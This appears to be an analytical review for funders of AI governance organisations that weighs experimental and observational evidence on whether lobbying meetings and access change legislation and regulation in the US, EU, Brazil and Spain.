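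In the comparison group, 32% of towns already used them. Attending the session raised the probability of use by 10 percentage points, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. If the invitation made no difference to those who stayed away, it raised adoption across all invited towns by about four points. The 10-point figure is the better guide to how a session affects a mayor who attends, while the four-point figure better reflects what an organisation achieves by sending out invitations.

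A separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, supports the idea that the evidence itself mattered. On average, the officials would give up the equivalent of about $36 from a budget the researchers gave them to learn a study's results. They also moved their beliefs towards its findings on average, although about a quarter did not change their beliefs at all.

The session may have changed policy simply by telling mayors that reminder letters existed, or by making them think more about tax collection. Hjort and colleagues reply that a third of the comparison towns already used the letters, and that the session did not increase the use of another common tax policy, but they don't entirely rule these explanations out. For a funder, the fact that the session changed policy matters more than whether the studies or one of these other effects caused the change.

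This result is a limited guide to lobbying because the policy was easy to adopt. The letters cost little, and a Brazilian mayor has considerable power to adopt such a policy without waiting for a legislature. No organised opponent was arguing to the mayors against the letters, and the mayors trusted the association that invited them.

A newer experiment, covering 5,678 municipalities in Spain, varied the source of the information. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues had different institutions send local politicians the same research. The research was about improving a town's Wikipedia page, which can bring in more money from tourists. A summary by the la Caixa Foundation lists the senders as two think tanks and two newspapers, with opposing ideologies in each pair, and a prestigious foreign university.

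Adoption rose by 65% compared with towns that received nothing when the source shared the politicians' ideology, but did not rise when the source had the opposite ideology. The politicians were just as willing to look at information from the other side, so the difference arose after they had seen it. The 65% is a relative increase, so it would mean few extra towns if hardly any were making the change anyway.

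Of these experiments, the Spanish one is the best evidence that the messenger matters, because the content was the same for each messenger and the policy had no obvious political slant. Its result also fits what congressional staffers said about think tanks that shared their views. Newspapers were as effective as think tanks with politicians who shared their ideology. Neither needed a meeting to influence these politicians.

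### What the null results rule out

The experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying* could have missed effects of about two percentage points, so they don't prove that lobbying fails. The range for the advocate's effect on cosponsorship ends at about three points. The advocate therefore probably did not do as well as Zelizer had the year before, but could still have raised cosponsorship by two points, which would be two more cosponsors on a bill in a chamber of 99. In the 2018 experiment, none of the 96 contacted legislators tweeted, but that could easily happen even if the email would persuade 2% of legislators.

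Average effects can also miss the legislators who matter most. In the first experiment with the college's lobbyist, Camp and colleagues left out a handful of party leaders because the lobbyist had to contact them regardless of random assignment. In the 2018 experiment, they left out chamber leaders and the holders of key committee posts. These legislators can advance or block a bill, and under the subsidy model, helping committee leaders should achieve the most. The lobbyist was willing to leave contact with ordinary members to chance, which may suggest that lobbyists expect their work with leaders to have more effect.

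Another difficulty is that all the lobbyists already had strong relationships in these legislatures. The draw gave some legislators an extra briefing, but the others still had years of acquaintance with the lobbyists. Any trust built over those years would affect both groups, so comparing them cannot measure its effect. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of one more contact, not the effect of having the lobbyist there at all, which is closer to what a funder of a whole organisation wants to know.

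Timing may matter even more. Camp and colleagues point out that the bills' contents were largely settled by the time the briefings began, and that in the Northern state the bills were already heading for a vote. Lobbyists could still have influenced an earlier draft or persuaded a committee to add a clause. An organisation that gets one sentence into a bill before its introduction might have more influence than one that later adds ten cosponsors, but these experiments would detect only the cosponsors.

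The outcomes are also public and require fairly little of a legislator. The college's lobbyist said that a supportive tweet would be a big "win" to share with superiors, so the measure mattered to at least one lobbyist. But a tweet doesn't commit a legislator to spending money on student aid, and a legislator who presses for aid in a budget meeting may never tweet about it. Cosponsorship takes more commitment, but it is also a limited measure of support. Hardly anyone would want to oppose the scholarships for future officers in Zelizer's bill, yet it failed because the state did not want to pay for them.

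Some influence may also reach the comparison group. In the Southern legislature, many members shared office suites, and their assistants talked in the common room where Zelizer had his desk. When one legislator was briefed on a bill, an unbriefed officemate became more likely to cosponsor it too. Combining the two years, Zelizer estimated this indirect effect at about 60% of the direct one. An experiment that assumes such officemates are unaffected will underestimate a briefing's effect. This probably doesn't explain the advocate's result, though, because the advocate had no visible direct effect to pass on.

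It is uncertain how far these findings apply to disputed bills. Zelizer warns that the veterans' bills were popular and obscure, so legislators had little other information about them. On a prominent issue, legislators would already know more, and a briefing might have less effect. Camp and colleagues add that party leaders, the media and the public also press legislators on many of the same decisions. These pressures cannot all have large and independent effects, so most of the appeals a legislator hears must change very little.

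## Records of real meetings compared with later decisions

The experiments mostly tested one extra contact with an ordinary legislator. Public records of meetings cover years of contact with some of the most powerful officials in Europe and the United States, and researchers can compare these records with the rules those officials later adopted. The meetings were not arranged at random, so every study of them has a selection problem. Even so, these studies provide the best evidence that access predicts outcomes.

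### What the registers record and miss

The European Commission publishes records of the meetings that its Commissioners, their cabinets and its Directors-General hold with outside organisations. Logeart collected these records for 2014 to 2023. Her December 2024 draft gives the total number of meetings as 36,101 in one place and 39,098 in another, but the discrepancy should matter little because her results mostly depend on whether an organisation had met anyone at all. Half of the 7,525 organisations in the records had no more than two meetings in almost nine years. BusinessEurope, Google, Airbus and BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, had more than 250 each.

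Logeart's records leave out the officials below Director-General, who do most of the drafting. The records also seem to miss most contact between public authorities and the Commission. Only 2% of the comments that public authorities sent on draft regulations came from an authority with a recorded meeting. Yet by one of her measures, 34% of public authorities' comments succeeded, compared with 28% of companies' comments. National ministries can also reach the Commission in ways the register does not cover, such as through expert committees.

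Political priorities also affect who appears in the register. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026) reports an analysis by the news outlet Table.Media of meetings with Commissioners' cabinets. NGOs had 16% of the meetings, down from 22% during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president. Companies had 40% and trade associations 29%. An NGO whose meetings fell by a quarter over that time may have been working just as well as before.

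Members of the European Parliament declare their own meetings, so a member with none declared may have met nobody or may not have filled in the form. A lobbyist can also visit the building without any member declaring a meeting. Researchers who count missing declarations as zero meetings will underestimate access, probably most for the members who least like to disclose it. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, including those about AI, but these also depend on what the department chooses to enter.

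In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews important draft rules on the president's behalf. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, explain that critics in the 1980s complained about private meetings between lobbyists and reviewers. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the office to log its meetings with outsiders about rules under review. The log covers only the review, so it would not record a year of earlier talks between an organisation and the agency that wrote the rule.

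### Meetings and comments on EU regulations

Logeart's study of 482 draft regulations is the most detailed test of whether organisations with access get more of what they ask for. Of the 129,153 comments on the drafts, 119,593 came from citizens, 1,241 were anonymous, and 8,319 came from organisations. Logeart counted an organisation as having access if it had at least one recorded meeting before the Commission adopted the regulation. The meeting could have been years earlier, on any subject, and with anyone the register covers. About a third of the organisations' comments came from those with access under this loose definition.

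For the text-reuse measure, Logeart required a shared run of five words, ignoring punctuation and common words. This rule is transparent but crude, because a company that quotes a clause to defend it could count as successful if the Commission then deletes the clause. Long comments also have more chances to match. Doubling the number of words in a comment raises its odds of success by about 130% on this measure, but by only about 16% when GPT-4 judges success.

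GPT-4 listed the substantive changes in each article, extracted the requests from each comment, and judged whether the changes met those requests. A comment counted as a success if at least one of its requests was met. Which group appears most successful depends on the measure. Business associations have the highest success rate by text reuse, at 35%, while environmental organisations have the highest by GPT-4's assessment, at 21%.

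Logeart also read a random sample of the comments that GPT-4 had judged successful. Many, especially those from companies, had won an exemption for the commenter's own sector. Others had delayed when a regulation took effect, by as much as ten years for environmental rules. An association of farm machinery makers sent marked-up edits to a regulation on lighting products, and the final text changed exactly as the association had asked.

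These changes can be worth a lot to the organisations that want them, but they leave most of the regulation as it was. On average, the Commission changed about 11% of a draft's binding text, and only about 11% of those changes could be linked to a particular comment through text reuse. It adopted 62 of the drafts unchanged.

### Comparing similar comments

Organisations with access write longer comments and differ in other ways, so Logeart used two methods to compare similar comments. One, propensity score matching, first estimates how likely each comment was to come from an organisation with access. The estimate uses the comment's length, vocabulary and language, the organisation's type and origin, and the regulation. She then matched comments from organisations with access to comments that were about as likely to come from one but did not. The two groups no longer differed significantly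 on any of the characteristics she checked, but matching left only 3,802 of the 8,319 comments.

Her other method, Mahalanobis distance matching, keeps all the comments and gives them different weights, but some differences remain. For example, business associations still wrote 43% of the comments with access and 30% of those without.

Neither method accounts for an organisation's budget. Logeart had data on staff numbers but did not use them, because they would class BusinessEurope and WWF's European office as small. *Firm Lobbying in the European Union* (Wiedemann, 2022), which also used records of Commission meetings, found that larger and more profitable companies lobby more. Some of the apparent effect of access may therefore come from having the money to hire good lawyers.

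In the propensity score sample, access raised the odds of success by about 29% on either measure. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the probability of success rose by less than 29%, although Logeart's draft sometimes describes the result as a 29% rise in probability. Measured by text reuse, 29% of organisations' comments succeeded, which is odds of 0.29/0.71, or 0.408. Raising those odds by 29% gives 0.527, which is a probability of 0.527/1.527, or about 34.5%.

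By the same calculation, the success rate on the GPT-4 measure rises from 13% without access to about 16% with it. Access is therefore associated with about three to six more successes per hundred comments. These estimates are quite uncertain, with rough 95% confidence intervals for the success rate with access of 30% to 39% by text reuse and 13.5% to 19% by GPT-4. The other matching method gives slightly smaller effects, with the odds of success 25% higher by text reuse and 22% higher by GPT-4, and the GPT-4 result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

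An association of this size is useful for prediction but a weak guide to any single case. Knowing that a comment succeeded makes it only slightly more likely that the organisation behind it had access. Few of the regulations also resemble AI policy. Health and food safety accounted for 132 and agriculture for 64, while the Commission's department for digital policy accounted for three.

### Who they met and how often

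The effect varies a lot with the official's rank and the number of meetings. The table below shows Logeart's estimates for the GPT-4 measure, converted to probabilities by assuming that 13% of comments would succeed without the access in question. "Presidency" here means the Commission's President and Vice-Presidents and the EU's foreign policy chief.

| Access before adoption | Odds ratio | Success rate, starting from 13% |
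|---|---|---|
| Any recorded meeting | 1.29 | 16.1% |
| With the Presidency | 1.63 | 19.6% |
| With a Director-General | 1.52 | 18.5% |
| With another Commissioner | 1.41 | 17.4% |
| With a cabinet member | 1.26 | 15.9% |
| 1 to 3 meetings | 1.01 | 13.1% |
| 4 to 8 meetings | 1.17 | 14.9% |
| 9 to 26 meetings | 1.52 | 18.5% |
| 27 to 311 meetings | 1.49 | 18.2% |

Organisations with one to three meetings did no better than those with none, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the average. Organisations with at least 27 meetings did about as well as those with 9 to 26, so going from 20 meetings to 200 may add nothing. The counts are also cumulative, so a comment written in 2022 can have eight years of recorded meetings behind it, compared with only two for a comment written in 2016.

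The estimates for the different ranks overlap because organisations that meet the Presidency usually meet other officials too. When Logeart put all four ranks into one model, only access to the Presidency still had a clear effect. Meetings with cabinet members had no clear effect, which is hard to reconcile with the view that these advisers are critical go-betweens. Cabinets may see so many organisations that a meeting hardly sets any of them apart. A Vice-President has less time and probably sees mostly organisations that the Commission already takes seriously. In that case, the meeting would predict success very well even if nothing said in it made a difference.

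Awad and Minaudier's model of persuasion through go-betweens is a reason to be cautious about rank. If a junior adviser persuaded a Vice-President, these data would show only a meeting with the cabinet.

### When an organisation's contacts leave office

Access and success could go together for several reasons. Organisations may use meetings to explain their evidence, to get to know officials who then favour them, or to learn how the Commission works. Or they may get both meetings and concessions because they are good at lobbying. Logeart tried to separate these explanations using the change of Commission in December 2019, when von der Leyen's team replaced Jean-Claude Juncker's.

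Some officials whom organisations had met under Juncker stayed on and others left. When a contact leaves, an organisation loses the connection but keeps whatever it learned about the institution. If knowledge or quality explained its success, past meetings with officials who left should predict success about as well as those with officials who stayed. Meetings held after the Commission adopted a regulation provide another check, because they cannot have affected the text. If they predict success, it is probably because good organisations get more meetings.

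For comments sent under von der Leyen, past meetings with officials who had stayed raised the odds of success by about 60%, which would raise a 13% success rate to about 19%. Neither past meetings with officials who had left nor meetings after adoption had a detectable effect.

Most surprisingly, meetings held between three months before the draft's publication and the regulation's adoption did not help either, though they were the most likely to be about the regulation itself. After allowing for an organisation's other access, even the top of the 95% interval would raise a 13% success rate to only about 15%. This is some evidence against expecting much from a burst of meetings that an AI policy organisation reports while a rule is open for comment.

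Logeart concludes that political connections matter more than information, but the officials who stayed were not a random selection. Frans Timmermans, Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis all served under Juncker and became von der Leyen's three executive vice-presidents. An organisation that had met one of them had a contact at the rank where access best predicts success, so the test may have measured rank as much as connection. The test also depends on an organisation's quality staying the same over time, which is doubtful if the organisation has just doubled its staff.

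A later version deals with part of this problem. According to the abstract in Logeart (2025), it compares the same organisations at times when their connections were active and times when they were not. This removes the effect of any difference between organisations that stays constant, including most of the difference in wealth. The abstract also makes a stronger claim than the 2024 draft, which called its evidence suggestive. It describes political connections as "the key driver of success through access".

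If that is right, much of what a successful organisation has built up depends on particular people staying in their jobs. A change of government will end many of the connections behind its past meetings, even though its meeting total will stay the same.

### Lobbying the White House's review of rules

OIRA reviews a final rule after the agency has dealt with public comments and written what it hopes is the last version. Haeder and Yackee studied 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups lobbied OIRA on only 126 of them. For these rules, they used plagiarism software to compare the agency's text before the review with the text it published afterward. On average, 18% of the text differed, and in half of the rules 11% or less did.

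Rules changed more when more groups lobbied. Each additional group was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change. Lobbying firms, which tend to have more experience and money, were each associated with about two points more change.

This outcome measures lobbying success less directly than Logeart's does, because it shows how much the text changed but not in whose favour. If OIRA made a rule stricter after twenty companies had asked for a weaker one, the companies' lobbying would still seem effective. Haeder and Yackee got similar results when they weighted the changes by importance, but this weighting does not show which side the changes favoured.

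Two of their examples do show changes in the direction a group wanted. In one, drug companies lobbied on a Food and Drug Administration rule, and one group asked in a document for a delay for a common asthma medicine. The final rule gave that medicine another year. In the other, the union of judges who hear Social Security appeals met OIRA about limits on the judges' discretion. The final rule dropped a minimum number of cases per year and turned a compulsory scheduling programme into a three-year pilot.

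Haeder and Yackee note that the association they found may not be causal. They compared 119 lobbied rules with one another, not with rules that weren't lobbied. A rule that would cost an industry billions will attract more groups, and will also get more attention from the president's staff whether or not those groups turn up. The researchers controlled for economic significance, length and the number of earlier reviews, but controversy is hard to measure.

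### Agreement among lobbyists

Haeder and Yackee expected OIRA to change rules more when lobbyists agreed with one another, because it could then grant a request without angering an opposing group. But in their most direct test, rules lobbied by only one type of group, either business or public interest, changed no more than rules lobbied by both. When they instead sorted groups by the party each group donated to, the combined measure again showed no effect.

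They then counted the meetings with only business groups. Each one was associated with 2.3 points more change, a statistically significant result. They found no significant effect for meetings with only public interest groups, and concluded that these groups do not seem to have the same influence.

Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The estimate for public interest groups is larger, at 5.0 points per meeting, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11. *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*, by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, reports that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The business-only count also rises with the total amount of lobbying, so part of its estimated effect may just reflect the finding that more lobbying goes with more change.

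An AI policy organisation will usually face companies on the other side, so how well it does when unopposed may not matter much. It would be more useful to know whether its presence reduces what the companies get, which the study did not test directly.

### A meeting that anyone can have

According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *OIRA's All-You-Can-Meet Policy in Practice*, a government spokesman said that OIRA had never refused a meeting to anyone who asked. Haeder and Yackee also describe OIRA as meeting anyone who asks. The spokesman said that an executive order required this, but the Center, an advocacy group critical of industry lobbying, replies that no such requirement exists.

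If so, a meeting at OIRA shows that an organisation knew about the review, asked in time and sent somebody. It is almost no evidence that officials value the organisation's work, because they would have met it regardless. An organisation could list a dozen such meetings in its annual report just by requesting them. A meeting with a Commission Vice-President is better evidence of standing, because Vice-Presidents have to turn many people away.

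Although access is open, attendance has been unequal. The researchers' article in The Regulatory Review covers nearly 800 meetings on 315 regulations. Industry groups, together with the law and lobbying firms that often work for them, made up almost two-thirds of attendance. A rule on whether college courses lead to decent jobs drew the most interest, with 17 meetings and 43 groups.

A meeting that is easy to get can still affect the outcome. Haeder and Yackee suggest that OIRA uses lobbying to gauge how much opposition a rule will cause. Preparing for a meeting takes time, so requests from twenty groups are evidence that many people care about the rule, even if OIRA refuses nobody. On this theory, the number of groups matters more than what any of them says, and a single organisation would have little influence.

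Critics have drawn stronger conclusions. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* repeats an earlier finding that rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change than rules without them. Haeder and Yackee point out that earlier studies relied on OMB's own record of whether a rule had changed, which can count a new comma as a change. They also mention a review of 11 rules by Congress's auditors. For seven of the rules, some changes OMB recommended resembled what outside parties had asked for, but the auditors did not conclude that those parties had caused the changes.

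In *Influenced or Influencer?*, Cattaneo (2022) argues that there is little evidence of improper influence on OIRA, and at least as much evidence that the meetings improve rules. Cattaneo adds that OIRA discloses more about its meetings than almost any other federal body, and calls the agencies "even-blacker boxes". OIRA may have a reputation for being open to lobbyists partly because it keeps a log of meetings that critics can count.

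Cattaneo's argument is compatible with Haeder and Yackee's results. If a hospital group shows OIRA that a deadline is impossible and the agency moves it, the group has had influence without anyone acting improperly. A funder who wants to know whether meetings change policy should count this case, but someone worried about industry capture could reasonably exclude it.

### Contacts before a rule is proposed

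Agencies have often worked on a rule for years before OIRA sees the final version. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee studied the earliest stage, when officials are still deciding what to propose. No log covers conversations with officials at this stage, so Yackee used the early notices that agencies sometimes publish to ask for views before they write a proposal. She took 19 transport rules that had begun with such a notice, sampled the people who had responded, and had students telephone them. Of those reached, 133 agreed to take part.

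About 39% of those who answered the question had also spoken or written privately to officials about the rule. Coders read the documents and judged whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation, and whether the respondent had wanted that shift. Respondents with private contact had an 82% chance of getting the shift they wanted, compared with 58% for those without. The odds ratio is about 3.4, but odds ratios can mislead when the outcome is common, and here the probability was less than one and a half times as high with private contact.

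This effect is much larger than Logeart's, but the outcome is far easier to achieve. An agency that suggested ten new requirements and then dropped one would count as moving towards less regulation, and everyone who wanted less would count as successful. In 68 of the 91 successes, the respondent wanted less regulation and the agency provided less. All the respondents on one rule share the same result, so the study has 19 separate outcomes, not 133. Yackee adjusted the margins of error for this, but 19 is still a small number.

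The respondents also described their own contacts, sometimes years later, and people whose side won may remember a phone call better than people whose side lost.

Private contact seemed to matter more for stopping rules than for shaping them. It raised the chance of the desired shift by 41 percentage points on rules that agencies later withdrew, compared with 18 on rules they completed. Yackee treats this difference as only suggestive because the withdrawn rules involved 41 respondents. The difference fits with the advantages that defenders of the status quo have at every stage.

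The most useful finding for judging a meeting count may be who made the contacts. State and federal officials made 39% of them, more than business did, and they rated their own influence highest. People who had private contact with the agency were also more likely to have given it data or draft wording. The conversations may have worked because these people had something the rule-writers needed, as the subsidy theory predicts. An organisation without it might get much less from the same number of calls.

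### What share prices reveal

Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, studied early meetings at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which left the Federal Reserve to write many of the detailed rules. The bank decided to publish logs of its staff's meetings with outsiders, including those held before it proposed a rule. Libgober collected 904 logs and identified which companies had met staff about which rules.

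Libgober used share prices because no earlier draft exists to compare with a proposed rule. If a rule is better for a company than investors expected, the company's shares should rise within minutes of the announcement. Libgober found the exact release times of 52 proposed rules. For each company that had met staff, he looked for a similar competitor that had not lobbied on the rule, matching them on market value, political spending, the number of lawyers in senior posts and the number of analysts following the company.

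After a proposal came out, shares in companies that had met staff gained about half a standard deviation more than usual, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a share's movements over the same length of time. Shares in their closest competitors gained a quarter to a third of a standard deviation more than usual. The difference was worth $1.5 billion to $5 billion in total to the companies that had met staff.

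Companies that commented on a proposal showed no such advantage. When the Federal Reserve announced final rules, their shares moved almost exactly like those of their closest competitors. Yet the Fed granted at least part of one of the first three requests in about three-quarters of 215 comments, though it granted all three in full in only 5%. A concession such as a later deadline often helps the whole industry, including companies that did not ask for it.

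Libgober's explanation is that officials have the most freedom before they publish a proposal, and that the staff who write it have more freedom at that stage than their bosses. For example, three Federal Reserve staff members attended more than half of the early meetings on a rule about debit card fees, while the chairman, Ben Bernanke, attended one. The staff surveyed banks' costs and proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction. Several governors doubted that the Federal Reserve should set prices at all, and the proposal drew about 11,000 comments. The final rule kept the cap but raised it to about 21 cents.

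This seems to conflict with the Commission data, where access to the top predicts success best, but the two sets of records cover different people. Logeart has no data on the Commission's drafting staff, so she cannot test whether meeting them matters more than meeting a Vice-President. She also measures changes after the draft, when Libgober would expect the staff to have made their main choices. An organisation that briefs working-level officials a year before a proposal may therefore have more influence than its absence from the Commission's register would suggest.

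Libgober is careful about cause and effect. Companies with the most to lose from a rule are the most likely to ask for a meeting. If the rule then turns out milder than investors feared, those companies will gain the most, even if the meetings changed nothing. Matching companies on size and political spending reduces this problem, but it cannot remove differences in how much a particular rule would hurt each company.

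### What access is worth to a company

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator and found that their revenue fell when the senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy and procedure had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection itself.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) reached a similar view by tracking the issues lobbyists worked on. When a politician moved to a committee that handled different issues, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up those issues too. This makes more sense if lobbyists sell a relationship than if they sell expertise in one subject. Egerod and coauthors review research that also suggests such connections benefit lobbyists.

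These studies are good evidence that clients value access, and they handle selection better than a simple comparison of connected and unconnected lobbyists. But revenue doesn't measure what clients get for their money. A company might pay a former Senate aide for early news of a bill, or because its rivals have hired one, even if no law changes as a result. Some clients may also be wrong about what they are buying.

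Brown and Huang (2020) studied corporate visits to the Obama White House using visitor logs for 2009 to 2015. According to Hughes's *The Pitfalls of Pay to Play*, they found that visits were associated with higher share prices and more government contracts. They also used the 2016 election to test the effect of losing access, and found that companies with access to the Obama White House did worse on the stock market after the result than similar companies without it. Lost access may not explain the difference, because an election changes many policies at once and companies close to one administration may be in industries that the next one dislikes.

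The Cato Institute's *All the President's Friends*, a brief on the same research, lists winning government contracts among the ways a company can benefit from meeting officials. If a meeting helps a supplier win a software contract, it may be worth millions to the supplier without changing policy. Similarly, Logeart and Bomare found that organisations that hired EU staff became more likely to win EU contracts or grants.

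How share prices react to a decision also depends on what investors already expected. Suppose they think a rule is equally likely to cost a company $200 million or nothing, so the shares already reflect a loss of $100 million. If the agency announces the version that costs nothing, the company's value rises by $100 million, even if officials chose that version before meeting anyone. If the company's lobbying won the concession but the news leaked a month earlier, the shares would not move on the day of the announcement.

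A very small change to a rule can also produce a large gain for one company. An exemption for a single type of payment network might be worth billions to the network's owner without changing anyone else's obligations. Many AI governance organisations want policies that could have the reverse effect. A law that made every developer report serious accidents could change the whole industry's behaviour, but if it cost them all about the same, comparing their share prices would not detect it.

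## Studies that follow issues to their outcome

Every regulation in Logeart's study already had a published draft, and OIRA reviewed rules that were nearly final. An organisation asking for a new law faces the earlier risk that officials never act on its request. To measure that risk, researchers need to sample issues that people lobbied on, without regard to whether policy changed, and follow each one long enough to see what happened. Such studies show how often policy changes when people lobby on it and what the winning side usually has, while comparing comments on the same rule shows whether organisations with meetings get more than those without.

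Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) took this approach in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They sampled organisations from the reports that lobbyists file with the US Congress, so the most active organisations were the most likely to be selected. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue they had worked on, which kept lobbyists from choosing their proudest victory. This produced a sample of 98 issues, from trade relations with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers held more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002 and tracked each issue for about four years.

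The researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", whether or not they worked together. Most issues had two sides, one seeking a change and one defending the status quo. The 214 sides included 2,221 prominent participants, about 40% of them government officials.

### How often policy changed

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
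| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

By the end, policy had changed on 40 of the 98 issues. When a change was significant, meaning it was likely to have a large effect on the people it targeted, its advocates usually got most or all of what they wanted. On 67 issues, lobbying had begun before the two-year period in which the researchers first studied them, and on 87 it continued afterwards.

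These figures are a base rate for issues that somebody lobbied on, and an organisation's success rate could be quite different. On 22 issues, rival sides wanted different changes, so an organisation that asked for a new policy could still lose if a different one was adopted.

Sides seeking change were more likely than defenders of the status quo to meet legislators and mobilise their members, yet they usually lost. This is probably because defenders can often win without meeting anyone, but a raw comparison of meetings with success could make meetings look harmful.

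*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes one campaign in the sample that had almost everything a funder could hope to see. In early 1999, telephone companies and trade associations asked a junior member of Congress to lead an effort to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported the idea, including consumer groups, and nobody organised against it. The coalition had hired a former White House counsel. In May 2000 the House passed the bill with only two votes against.

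Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed the tax cut. In October supporters tried to attach it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the time the next Congress met, the budget surplus that would have paid for it was gone. A progress report written in June 2000 could have listed excellent access, a champion and an almost unanimous vote, yet the campaign did not succeed within the four years. Federal courts ended part of the tax several years later.

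### Resources on competing sides

Baumgartner and colleagues combined ten measures of each side's resources, including its lobbyists, spending, campaign contributions and former officials, into an index. The index's correlation with success was 0.08 after both two and four years, which means it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in success. For individual organisations, the correlations between various resources and success ranged from −0.04 to 0.08.

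One reason is that rich and poor organisations are often on the same side of an issue. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so the difference in budget between a wealthy company and a small charity on that side cannot explain who won. This also limits what funders can infer from a grantee's success, because an organisation that had 200 meetings with officials can report the same win as an ally that had none.

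Another reason is that large efforts attract large opposition. In the fight over President Clinton's proposed Patients' Bill of Rights, opponents reported spending $41 million on lobbying and supporters reported spending $20 million. The biggest single spender, the American Medical Association, was on the side that spent less.

One side had a much larger share of the resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of the status quo had the advantage on seven of these and kept the existing policy on six. Sides seeking change had the advantage on the other twelve, and policy changed on five. Baumgartner and colleagues take these results as a sign that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are unbalanced. But five out of twelve is 42%, almost exactly the rate of change across all 98 issues, so the evidence that a large advantage helps sides seeking change is very weak.

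Resources matter somewhat more in their statistical models, which also account for allies and opposition. When a side defending the status quo moved from the 20th to the 80th percentile in its resource advantage over opponents, its predicted chance of success after two years rose from 76% to 94%. For challengers, the same move raised the predicted chance of at least modest change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect had shrunk for defenders and disappeared for challengers. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008) presents a later version of the model for challengers, in which the 95% interval for the effect includes zero even after two years.

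### Allies inside government

Having allies in government predicted success better than money did. The researchers counted officials as allies only if they were actively working for a side's goal and played a prominent part in the debate, so agreeing to a meeting was not enough. They also ranked allies, with the White House and congressional party leaders at the top, and committee leaders and senior department officials in the middle.

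Baumgartner reports that the side with more high-level allies won on 78% of the 23 issues where the sides could be compared. With only 23 issues, a rough 95% interval runs from 56% to 93%. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 50% of 58 issues.

The 78% also deserves some caution because a July 2008 manuscript of the book gives 45% (14 of 31 issues). The later table leaves out ties and issues with no opposing side, but leaving out issues would not raise the number of wins from 14 to 18. The researchers must also have changed how they counted allies or wins.

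The results for the president's administration are easier to check against the raw numbers. The last row of this table is the totals minus the other two rows, which assumes that no issue belongs in both.

| Position of the administration | Issues | Significant change within two years | Significant change within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting change | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Defending the status quo | 18 | 1 | 3 |
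| Not active | 68 | 9 | 16 |

In the models, a side defending the status quo had an 88% chance of success after two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. If the administration opposed change, challengers' chance of achieving it fell from 24% to 6%.

Allies lower down seem to matter much less. Having more committee leaders and senior department officials on a side was associated with slightly more success, with correlations of up to 0.18. Having more ordinary members of Congress and agency officials was associated with slightly less success after two years, with a correlation of −0.14. Baumgartner and colleagues describe these low-level allies as helpful, but the correlation in their table is negative. Citizen groups had more low-level allies than businesses did, but fewer than half as many at the top. An organisation that briefs many ordinary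 offices may therefore be gaining the allies who are least predictive of success.

Meeting counts might reveal little about which side will win, as the fight over trade with China shows. In *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2014), a business lobbyist describes weekly strategy meetings and regular contact with the White House. A congressional leader on the other side describes weekly meetings with unions, environmental groups and campaigners for Tibet. Both campaigns were well organised and had allies in Congress, but the president supported the business side, which won. The congressional leader complained that the White House could offer members help with other things they wanted, such as a road project.

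### When an official becomes a leader

If allies predict success, funders will want to know how organisations get them. Mahoney and Baumgartner used the same 98 issues to study when officials become active leaders, which takes far more effort than signing a letter. One lobbyist in the original study complained that a close ally had voted the right way but "did not twist arms". The lobbyist thought the ally wanted donations from the technology companies on the other side. A grantee could still report a meeting with such an ally, and the ally's vote, to its funder.

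An increase of one standard deviation in a side's overall resources was associated with 46% more officials leading on that side. White House support was associated with 77% more, though this figure is probably inflated because the count seems to include White House officials. An individual organisation's lobbying expenditure and campaign contributions had no clear effect once the model included its side's resources.

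Mahoney and Baumgartner conclude that officials choose, from the many causes they could take up, those with a good chance of success. A large coalition and the support of a powerful colleague are signs of a good chance. This complicates the finding that allies predict success, because if officials join campaigns that are already likely to win, the winning side will have more allies even if those allies change nothing.

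The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers did not record when each participant joined. Lobbyists may have gathered around issues that powerful officials had already taken up. Based on their hundreds of interviews, Mahoney and Baumgartner think groups usually came first, but the statistical model cannot confirm this.

Their interviews do support Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory, which predicts that outside groups help allies with their work. An advocate working on an electricity law recalled "untold hours in one little conference room" in Senator Kennedy's office, going over the same proposals with staff. One recent session had lasted about six hours. A meeting count would treat that session the same as a fifteen-minute introduction.

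### Past power in existing policy

Money could still shape policy even though resources are only weakly linked to policy change. Baumgartner offers a simple model in which policy at any time equals the balance of power plus a random disturbance. If the balance of power stays the same over a few years, any change in policy must come from the disturbances. Lobbying resources would then have no correlation with change, even if they largely determined the existing policy.

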